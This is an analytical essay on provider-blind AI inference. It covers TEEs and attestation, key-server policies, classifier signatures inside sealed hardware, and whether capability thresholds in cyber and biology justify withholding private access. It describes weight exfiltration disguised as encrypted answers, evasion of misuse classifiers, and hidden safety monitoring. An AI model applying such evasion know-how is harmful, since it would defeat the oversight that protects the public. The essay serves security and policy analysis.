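Pattern Labs and Anthropic connect their design to a 2024 report on securing model weights by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND defines five security levels. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are for models whose theft would be especially dangerous, and they are meant to withstand attackers from state-sponsored hacking groups up to the most capable nations. RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at both levels, where it is available. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, it asks for three assurances:

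- The TEE includes protections against physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights is generated and stored inside the TEE.
- Somebody specifies, audits and signs the code in advance, and the audit confirms that it uses the weights only for running the model.

None of these concerns customers' text, so a developer could satisfy all three and keep every conversation.

Meeting the requirements for protecting weights would still give users some privacy. For models at SL4 and above, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that a developer may want to hide the weights from its own staff, starting when training begins. Engineers who cannot read a machine's memory to copy weights cannot read the prompts in that memory either. The developer would then see text only at points it had chosen, such as the API server, so a curious employee would have fewer places to read it. This would give less privacy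 than provider-blind inference, but it would address the common worry that employees of ordinary services might read prompts.

### Whether hiding prompts makes weights safer

Sealing the weights makes it cheaper to hide prompts later, because the developer has already built the key server, the attestation and much of the secure hardware. To hide prompts, it would still have to:

- move the API server's work into a TEE
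- give customers software that checks the attestation
- let outsiders inspect the code
- rebuild its safety checks to run where no one can watch them

The LessWrong essay predicts, with about 70% confidence, that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027.

Hiding prompts can also make weights harder to protect. Customers write the prompts, so any prompt could be hostile. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that bugs in the code that interprets incoming data could let an attacker take control inside the TEE, and they recommend keeping the program there as small as possible. Anthropic's loader is small for this reason. Moving the API server's logic into the same TEE as the weights would give attackers more code to exploit. A developer could avoid that by handling text in a second TEE, but this would make the system more complicated.

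A rival can also copy much of a model without access to its weights, by training another model on its answers. A TEE does not stop this, because the rival is using the service as intended. When Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distillation, it relied partly on the structure and subject matter of their prompts, which provider-blind inference would have hidden. A developer mainly worried about its model being copied therefore has a reason to keep reading customers' prompts.

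An attacker who did get control inside the TEE could also smuggle the weights out disguised as answers. If those answers were encrypted for the customer, no one at the provider could see that they were nonsense. Anthropic's post mentions one defence, limiting how much data can leave the servers that hold readable weights. The provider can enforce this limit whether or not it can read the data. At one megabyte a second, copying a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), stored as one byte each, would take more than 11 days.

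### Requiring a safety classifier's signature

Anthropic gave no details of how its loader might require a safety classifier's signature, but a simple version could work as follows. The classifier would check a prompt and, if it found no problem, sign a fingerprint of it. The loader would compute the fingerprint of the prompt it received and compare it with the signed one. If the signature were missing or belonged to another prompt, the loader wouldn't run the model.

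The signature would be useful even if the provider could read everything. Without it, an intruder in Anthropic's ordinary software, or an employee with too much access, might get answers by sending prompts straight to the loader, bypassing the classifiers.

The check can work with private inference if the classifier runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), where it could read text that nobody at the provider can see. On an ordinary API server, the provider can read the prompt, and the signature only guarantees that the check took place.

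The classifier would then need protection too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the program inside a TEE cannot safely contain the developer's secrets, because others could easily recover them by reverse-engineering it. If the classifier's rules were part of that program, attackers could study them. A developer could instead deliver the classifier encrypted, as it does the weights, but then the bank could not check what the classifier was looking for.

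The bank's best protection would be a strict limit on what the classifier can report. If each alert contains only one of eight categories and one of four severities, it has 32 possible values and carries at most five bits of information (log₂ 32). That is enough to report "cyber, high" but far too little to reveal a merger agreement. A dishonest provider could still use the classifier to find out, say, which prompts mentioned a particular company, by flagging only those. The provider also has to update classifiers as attackers learn to evade them. Customers have to approve each update if it changes the program's fingerprint, but encrypted updates would take effect without their approval.

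### Cohere's and OpenAI's private services

On 16 September 2026, Cohere began selling an encrypted version of Model Vault, which already gave each customer its own deployment of Cohere's models. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that existing customers pay nothing extra for encryption. The launch was well timed, because Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton had restricted their use of Anthropic's models after Anthropic changed its data retention, and Nvidia had moved sensitive work to its own models, according to a report by The Information that Kerner relays.

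Cohere's hardware closes a gap that Anthropic described in 2025 by running both the main processor and the graphics chips in protected modes and encrypting the link between them. According to Cohere, prompts and answers are hidden from its own operators and support staff, the cloud company, the software that manages the machines, the network and other customers. The weights presumably also sit in protected memory while the model runs, but Cohere does not promise in its security documentation to keep them secret, nor does it describe any checks for misuse there. Any check on the content would have to run inside the customer's vault, or Cohere's claim that it can't see the text would be false.

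Kerner noted that it was not entirely clear whether customers verify the machine only when it starts or on each request. Manoj Govindassamy, a Cohere director, said that every inference returns an attestation report. The difference probably matters less than it seems, because the bank's software encrypts each prompt with a key made inside the TEE it has verified, so a machine that Cohere substituted later could not decrypt the prompt.

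Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, promotes the company's models more for trust and control than for raw ability, so its service does not settle the harder question of what to do with the most dangerous models. OpenAI's Private Inference may, because *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) says it covers OpenAI's most powerful models, though without naming any. OpenAI introduced the service at its developer conference on 29 September and began the alpha test on 25 November. Businesses can register their interest through a form.

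OpenAI has released less detail than Cohere. Faisal reports that prompts and answers stay encrypted on isolated hardware whose security outsiders can verify, and that in theory OpenAI's engineers cannot read them. The company had not disclosed the technical design by late November, so outsiders do not know whether the hardware also protects the weights, who can inspect the code, or where the safety checks run.

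The last of these matters most to the dispute over access. OpenAI offers Private Safety Processing, its automated checks on customer-held records, alongside Private Inference. A diagram in OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* shows an API request entering that system. If the system ran on OpenAI's ordinary machines, OpenAI could read the text there, and Private Inference would be pointless for any customer using both. The checks would have to move into a TEE. The order of the releases at least fits a cautious plan. According to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки*, OpenAI began rolling out the safety system in September, two months before it let customers test inference it cannot see.

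| | Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted | OpenAI's Private Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Status in late November 2026 | On sale | Alpha test |
| Who cannot read prompts | Cohere, the cloud company and other customers | OpenAI, in theory |
| Who may use it | Model Vault customers | A small group of business customers |
| Models | Cohere's own | OpenAI's most powerful, according to Faisal, who names none |
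| Where safety checks run | The security documentation describes none | Undisclosed; OpenAI pairs it with Private Safety Processing |
| Whether it also hides the weights | No promise | Undisclosed |

OpenAI seems to intend private inference for the public too. Its job advertisement *Software Engineer, Private Computing* describes a team that builds private inference and storage for ChatGPT as well as the API, and mentions future consumer devices. Faisal notes that OpenAI trains on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, but already does not train on business data. If OpenAI could not read consumers' conversations, it would lose that training data, whereas the business version involves no such loss.

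### Capacity and speed

Encryption itself adds little delay. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up a terabyte, which a machine that decrypts 10 gigabytes a second would need 100 seconds to decrypt, once, at startup. The same machine would decrypt a 20-page merger agreement, about 60 kilobytes, in six millionths of a second.

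Slower movement of data between chips would be a larger drawback, but neither Cohere's security documentation nor OpenAI's announcement gives a figure for it. If protected mode reduces a chip's output by a share s, the provider needs 1/(1 − s) times as many chips. A service that used 1,000 chips would need 1,053 at a 5% loss and 1,250 at 20%. Large models also run on many chips at once, and the paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic does not cover the security of the links between those chips. Its design is therefore incomplete for the largest models, and the slowdown it would cause is also unmeasured.

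Giving each customer its own machines can cost far more than having customers share them. Suppose ten banks each need eight servers for one busy hour a day and two for the rest of the day, and their busy hours don't overlap. A shared service needs 8 + 9 × 2 = 26 servers, while separate machines for each bank would take 80. Cohere was already selling dedicated machines, which helps explain why it could add encryption without raising the price. OpenAI could avoid much of this cost by letting customers share protected machines.

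Suitable hardware also takes time to acquire, and IT之家 reported that OpenAI was still obtaining it in November. As long as it is scarce, OpenAI has to choose who gets private service whatever it thinks about misuse, and it may well put large business customers first. That choice would not necessarily reflect a safety policy.

### How a key server could enforce a restriction

Most limits on private service are contract terms or settings in a company's software. A key server can make some of them harder to break. The weights are useless until the server releases their key, so the developer can decide in advance which programs may run which models.

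Limiting private service by model is the simpler case. The developer encrypts each model with a different key and lists the fingerprints of the programs that may receive it. One program writes logs that the provider can read. A private program doesn't. If the private program's fingerprint is missing from the list for the strongest model, nobody can offer that model privately, even by mistake, because the program never gets the key. The rules might look like this:

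| Program requesting the key | Model below the capability threshold | Model above the capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program with readable logs | Release | Release |
| Private program without a safety check | Release | Refuse |
| Private program with a built-in safety check | Release | Release only for approved organisations |

The entries depend on the developer's policy views. A developer that wanted readable records of all use of its strongest models would refuse both private programs in the right-hand column, and one that opposed vetting would release every key.

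Limiting private inference by customer takes more work, because attestation identifies the program, not the person using it. With dedicated machines, the developer can put the customer's identity into the machine's start-up settings. If the signed attestation covers those settings, the key server can check the name against a list of approved organisations before releasing the key. With shared machines, one program serves many customers and receives the key before any of them has sent a request. The program therefore has to check a signed pass with each request, and the key server must release the key only to programs that do this. The pass could show only that its holder has been approved, without revealing a name.

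Such rules are only as secure as control over the list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three places to run the key server. The weakest is the cloud company's standard key service, because a thief who takes over the developer's administrator account can edit the policy, grant himself access and decrypt the weights. The same account could add a private program to the strongest model's list. Running the key server on the developer's own machine avoids this, but the developer then has to build it well and secure its connection over the internet. Putting it inside the TEE keeps the key from ever leaving protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's standards as effectively requiring this last option at SL4 and SL5.

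The developer also needs to remove the fingerprints of outdated programs from the list. If a version with a known flaw stays on it, an attacker can run that version and receive the key. Similarly, an old private program from before the developer added the safety check would let someone bypass the access rules.

For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline except when a machine needs to load the weights. This gives a thief fewer opportunities, and someone would also have to notice whenever a new machine started running the model.

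Customers could hold a key as well. Anthropic said it was exploring arrangements in which other parties check the trusted code and run independent key servers. Suppose the bank's key server controls the key to its prompts, Anthropic's controls the key to the weights, and both must approve the same program. The bank's server would block a switch to a program that logged prompts, and Anthropic's would block the removal of the safety check. A contract alone would not give either side this veto.

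A key server cannot take back a key it has already released. The program keeps the key in memory until it restarts, so to cut off a customer the developer has to stop the machine as well as remove the customer from the list. The developer can do this in its own data centre or a rented one. The key server also doesn't stop a thief who uses the bank's genuine pass, because the pass and the program are both correct.

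### Models on the customer's own hardware

Pattern Labs and Anthropic list deployment on customers' premises among the reasons to protect weights. Keeping prompts private is easier there than in the cloud. If our bank ran Claude on its own machines, its prompts would never need to leave the building, so it would not need a TEE to hide them from Anthropic. Anthropic would still need one to hide the weights from the bank.

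The bank could attack much more easily than an ordinary hacker because it would own the building and could take a server apart over several months with nobody watching. Researchers have published attacks in which someone with physical access to a server reads protected memory or steals the keys that sign attestations, in some cases with inexpensive equipment. The white paper quotes an industry body that defines the aim of confidential computing as making such an attack no longer "economically or logically viable". Viability depends on what the attacker stands to gain, and the weights of a leading model would justify a much bigger effort than one bank's merger agreement.

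A stolen model is also much harder to contain than a misused account, because the provider can close an account but can't recall a copy of the weights. Whoever has the copy can remove the safeguards and pass it on. An encrypted copy is a lasting risk even when the customer is honest. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that thieves may store encrypted weights and wait for a flaw that lets them decrypt the files. A copy that the bank forgot to delete when its contract ended could become readable years later.

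To protect the weights, a developer has good reason to vet customers who want to run its strongest models on their own hardware, even if it has no interest in reading their text. The checks would differ from those for private cloud service. If the customer were a bank, for example, the developer would need to know who owns it, who can enter the server room, whether the machines show signs of tampering and which governments could seize them. The questions the bank's lawyers planned to ask the model would hardly matter. An open-weight model needs none of these checks, since anyone can download it.

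The key server can still protect the model remotely if the bank's machines have to request a fresh key every day and erase the old one. A bank that lost its approval would lose the model within a day, unless it had already broken the hardware's security. Daily requests require a connection to the developer, which a classified military network may not allow. OpenAI avoided this problem in its Pentagon agreement by keeping its models in the cloud.

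## Whether a capability line can be drawn and held

A key server can be set not to unlock a dangerous model for a private program, but somebody has to decide which models are dangerous. That decision needs a good reason, because people who use those models lose their privacy. OpenAI and Anthropic already grade their models for danger, so their levels are the obvious candidates for where to draw the line.

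### The existing levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, sets two levels, High and Critical. It covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains in plain words the company's levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2.

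| | Lower level | Upper level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | High: gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering process without people |
| Anthropic, biology and chemistry | CB-1: could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon | CB-2: does the work of the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons |
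| OpenAI, cybersecurity | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws | Critical: exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without people, or invents and carries out new attacks on hardened targets from a general goal |

In cybersecurity, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Cyber High. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it named GPT-6 Astra its first model rated Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that GPT-6 Cyber received the same rating in November. In biology, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High as early as July 2025. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 but short of CB-2, and judged that Mythos 5.2 also falls short of CB-2.

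A ban on private inference at CB-2 would therefore restrict none of Anthropic's models today. A ban at Critical would restrict a lot of ordinary work, because people use the Astra models for general purposes. It might also rule out Private Inference, the service OpenAI is now testing, because it reportedly covers the company's most powerful models. A ban at High in biology would have started with ChatGPT agent and would probably cover most of the leading models OpenAI has released since.

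### When a developer isn't sure

OpenAI sometimes treats a model as having reached a capability level because it can't rule out that it has. In December 2025 it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Scores on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which players break into practice systems, had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber abilities in its next model, GPT-6 Astra, which it rated Critical a few weeks later.

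In biology, by contrast, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, and it released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that Mythos 5.2 has not reached CB-2 but complains that Anthropic never says what result would have counted as reaching it. In one exercise, teams of experts used the model on a problem involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic's judgement from these results may well be right, but a bank could not have predicted it from the numbers.

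This matters more if private service depends on the answer. Anthropic would then lose customers by declaring that a model had reached CB-2, as it seems to have done with the 30-day rule, and so would have a reason to find that the model falls just short. A precautionary approach like OpenAI's avoids that temptation only if the company sticks to it when a rating would drive customers away. It would also make honest users give up privacy because of an ability the model may not have.

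An outside tester has less to gain than the provider from placing a model above or below the capability line. But outside tests take time. The best public test of GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities appeared on 1 December, three months after OpenAI's own rating.

### What the levels were written to trigger

OpenAI defined its capability levels to decide how well it must guard a model and when it may release one. At High, it requires strong security for the model and safeguards against misuse before outsiders get access. At Critical, the April 2025 text required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI has since released Critical models, so it has presumably specified those safeguards or changed the rule.

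The table of these requirements does not cover who may use a model privately. A High or Critical rating is a good reason to want strong protection against misuse, but it doesn't establish whether a classifier sealed inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) provides enough protection.

OpenAI also measures High capability in biology against the tools available in 2021. That baseline is sensible for judging whether AI has made the world more dangerous, but a rule on private inference has to be based on what an attacker could get privately elsewhere today. If a free, downloadable model gave a novice the same help, a closed model could still be rated High, and withholding private access to it would achieve very little.

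Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, so a line based on what the underlying model can do would not separate them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says Fable is safe to offer to everyone because of its strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. A line based on what users can get out of each model would separate them, but only as long as those safeguards work. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, though it was still working to make its classifiers more robust and had chosen a wider safety margin in the meantime. In a private version of Fable, those classifiers would have to run inside the TEE, where Anthropic could not see attackers testing them.

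### The evidence in biology

The lower levels in biology rest on the claim that a novice with the model can do dangerous laboratory work that a novice without it can't. The best test is to give some novices a model and others only the internet, then compare their success rates.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reports such a trial. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to the two groups and gave them five laboratory tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic material. In the group with AI models, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core of the process, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the group with the internet alone.

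The trial is weak evidence that the models were harmless. So few people finished that a model could have doubled the success rate and the difference might still have looked like chance. The group with AI models did better on four of the five tasks, and 69% of them succeeded at cell culture, compared with 55% of the other group. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

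The models also date from mid-2025, and their successors are much stronger. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting lab work. But the mid-2025 models had also done well on written biology tests, and the novices who used them mostly failed at the lab work. Nobody has published a trial of this kind with 2026 models.

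CB-2 and Critical are about experts, so a trial with novices provides little evidence about them. Anthropic's phage exercise is more relevant. Of its 16 participants, 13 said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without Mythos 5.2, but people often misjudge how long a job would have taken them. Anthropic also found that the model overestimated how new its ideas were and relied on papers only loosely related to the problem. These are serious faults in a tool that is supposed to replace a rare expert.

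### The evidence in cybersecurity

Testers can measure cyber ability more directly, because a model can carry out the whole attack by computer, without a laboratory or hands-on skill. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

The network, called Zero Energy, imitates a firm that does sensitive commercial research, and AISI did not plant an attack route through it. It has separate zones for the corporate, management and research systems, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that monitors each machine for attacks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models started with a network connection and no passwords. Their only instruction was to gain control of the research zone by recovering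 its administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. They worked out new techniques and built or repaired their own tools. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

This is close to one of OpenAI's definitions of Critical, which requires new attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal. AISI's result therefore supports OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra, and AISI has no commercial interest in the outcome.

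The result does not show that the models can break into well-defended companies. Nobody was defending Zero Energy while the models attacked it, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials. The network was small, had no real users and used none of the cloud services that most firms depend on. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected systems more easily than AISI intended. Peter Haigh, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called the result a significant step up but warned against treating it as proof that a model could evade a capable security team.

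AISI also disabled the models' safeguards, as testers must to measure what a model can do. The test is therefore a good guide to which models belong above a capability line, but it is a poor guide to how much harm the public versions do in ordinary use, because those have their safeguards on.

A provider that can read its records has most of a day to notice an attack that lasts 15 hours and uses 73 million tokens. Under provider-blind inference, the provider would see a long burst of traffic that might equally come from a programming agent.

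The evidence on GPT-6 Cyber comes from real software. According to CNA, OpenAI says the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run, and that 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. OpenAI's researchers also used it to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classified as high severity. Mozilla's classification independently supports the Firefox figure, while the Linux figures come from OpenAI. The word "helped" does not specify how much people contributed.

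The evidence for dangerous ability is thus much stronger in cybersecurity than in biology. But the worst case is probably graver in biology, where OpenAI warns that a new pathogen could kill millions and that society would have few safeguards against it. A capability line in biology therefore has to rest mainly on the size of the possible harm, and people will draw it in different places depending on how much weight they give to unlikely catastrophes. Biology also has a better alternative to a ban than cybersecurity does, because a check on the topic of each answer, like the one Wybitul proposes, could run inside the TEE.

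### Anyone can run an open-weight model

Critics of any capability line can repeat the argument that a careful attacker will avoid the provider and run an open-weight model privately. If a downloadable model has the same dangerous ability, withholding private inference on a closed model only inconveniences honest people.

The strength of this objection depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates the lag in cybersecurity. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, from ones suited to a technically minded beginner to ones that need ten years' experience, and longer simulated attacks on networks. For each open-weight model, it then looked for an earlier closed model with similar results and counted the months between the two releases.

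GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched February's Claude Opus 4.6 on the short tasks. On the simulated attacks it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. That is a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI considers the simulated-attack figure weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated attacks than short tasks.

Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model in the study, sometimes refused a task, so AISI asked again. The open models were also cheaper. AISI estimates that one long attack run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either Opus model.

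Later and broader estimates are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scores as well on a cyber index kept by the research institute Epoch AI as the best closed models did 6 to 7 months earlier. On general ability, Epoch AI estimates an average lag of four months since January 2026. AISI's trends report gives a range of four to eight months, based on other organisations' data.

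None of these figures applies to biology. AISI's study tested only cyber abilities, and AISI warns against inferring anything about other abilities from it. Open-weight models might be close behind in virology or far behind, so using the cyber lag to decide when to lift a restriction on virology would be guesswork.

### One lag or several

AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months measures the time from an open model back to the closed model it has caught up with. A restriction on today's strongest model depends instead on how long open models will take to match it. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps made by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

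The record since then is mixed. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's counterpart, also assessed GLM-5.2 and concluded that it was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, then narrowed the gap. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network, in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI had reported only in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it.

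By that measure the lag was about three months, but by others it was longer. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, while the best American models reached step 28.5, and the two most reliable of them completed the attack in six and seven attempts out of ten. In a separate test on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never took full control, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20.

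A capability line can be set at "can do it at all" or "does it reliably", and the choice can change the date when a model crosses it by months. An attacker who succeeds one time in ten can keep trying, and ten independent attempts would give him about a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). On a real network, though, failed attempts may raise an alarm, which The Last Ones does not penalise.

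### What the restriction buys

Suppose a closed model crosses a capability line at release, its developer refuses to offer it privately, and an open-weight model matches it L months later. During those L months, a criminal who wants that capability has to use a service whose provider can read his prompts. After that, he can switch to the open model.

The benefit also depends on how much better the provider does with readable records. Say that criminals make a serious attempts a month with the strongest closed model, and that the provider stops a share r of them if it can read the text and a smaller share s if it can't but has a safety check inside the TEE. Withholding private inference then prevents about

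a(r − s)L

attacks. To take invented numbers, if a = 2, r = 70% and s = 40%, the rule prevents 2.4 attacks at a lag of four months and 4.2 at seven. If the built-in check works nearly as well as reading the records, r − s is close to zero and the rule prevents almost nothing, however far behind the open models are. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the figures that would settle this.

The restriction continues to burden honest users after L months unless the developer lifts it. A fixed line covers more models over time, since each new release is usually stronger than the last, and it still restricts old models that no longer offer an attacker anything special. The line has to rise as open-weight models improve for its benefits to justify the burden on honest users.

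Anthropic's 30-day rule, which governs records and not private inference as such, gives a sense of what this would mean. Anthropic says it will update its list of Covered Models as designations change, but it has named no condition for taking a model off. If each entry expired once open-weight models could be expected to catch up, on AISI's cyber figures, the dates would be these:

| Model | Designated | Expires with a 4-month lag | Expires with a 7-month lag |
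|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 9 October 2026 | 9 January 2027 |
| Fable 5.1 | 31 August 2026 | 31 December 2026 | 31 March 2027 |
| Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 9 March 2027 | 9 June 2027 |

On this schedule, customers would have had no private Fable model until October 2026 with the shorter lag, or January 2027 with the longer one. From then on they could always have one, but the newest available would be roughly four to seven months old with the shorter lag and seven to ten months old with the longer one. This is a mild loss for a lawyer checking a merger agreement. Epoch AI says the average gap between open and closed models this year is similar in size to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and many firms did useful work with GPT-5.

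A calendar is a crude way to run such a rule. Testing the open models directly would have been better, since evidence from Kimi K3 suggests they had not matched the April models by July, and no public result places any of them near GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy. A developer could lift the restriction on a model once an open-weight model scored within an agreed margin of it on such tests. Biology would need a separate test, and the restriction might last much longer there.

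Restricting a model may still be worth it for a time after an open-weight model matches it. Running a large model takes expensive hardware and some skill, which will deter a few would-be attackers. This reason is getting weaker, because Phala, NEAR AI and similar companies will host open-weight models on protected hardware for anyone who pays.

### Whether a few months help defenders

People who favour a line argue that even four to seven months can justify taking privacy away from some users, because the time is worth a lot if defenders use it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which those who protect computer systems can have the strongest models before attackers can get equivalents. AISI draws the same conclusion from the lag it reports.

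The argument works because a repaired flaw stays repaired. If defenders use GPT-6 Cyber to find a flaw in Linux this winter and the maintainers fix it, an open-weight model capable of finding that flaw in the spring will not find it in systems that have installed the fix. CNA reports that OpenAI had disclosed 304 critical findings and proposed repairs to the Linux maintainers, and that Mozilla had begun releasing fixes for Firefox.

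Maintainers and system administrators still have to repair their systems before the open models arrive. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a surge of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, which some people called "Black October", as the point when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. He expects the rise in reported vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. He also cites a Wall Street Journal report that cyberattack responders were under strain, which he takes as a sign that the system was working. If he is right about how long the rise will last, many systems will still be unpatched when the open models arrive, and hospitals and small firms with no security staff will probably be among the last to patch theirs.

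The defender's window is an argument for keeping the strongest abilities away from attackers, and private inference is only one way they might get them. A private service that refused to write exploits for anyone without approval would protect the window about as well as a ban, if its built-in check still worked when people split their work into innocent-looking pieces. The case for a ban is strongest where that is most doubtful, which for now is in cyberattacks.

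In biology, a few months would not be long enough to develop and stockpile a vaccine against a pathogen nobody has seen. A delay is still worth having because risk is lower while fewer people can make such a pathogen, but defenders would have made much less progress by the end of it.
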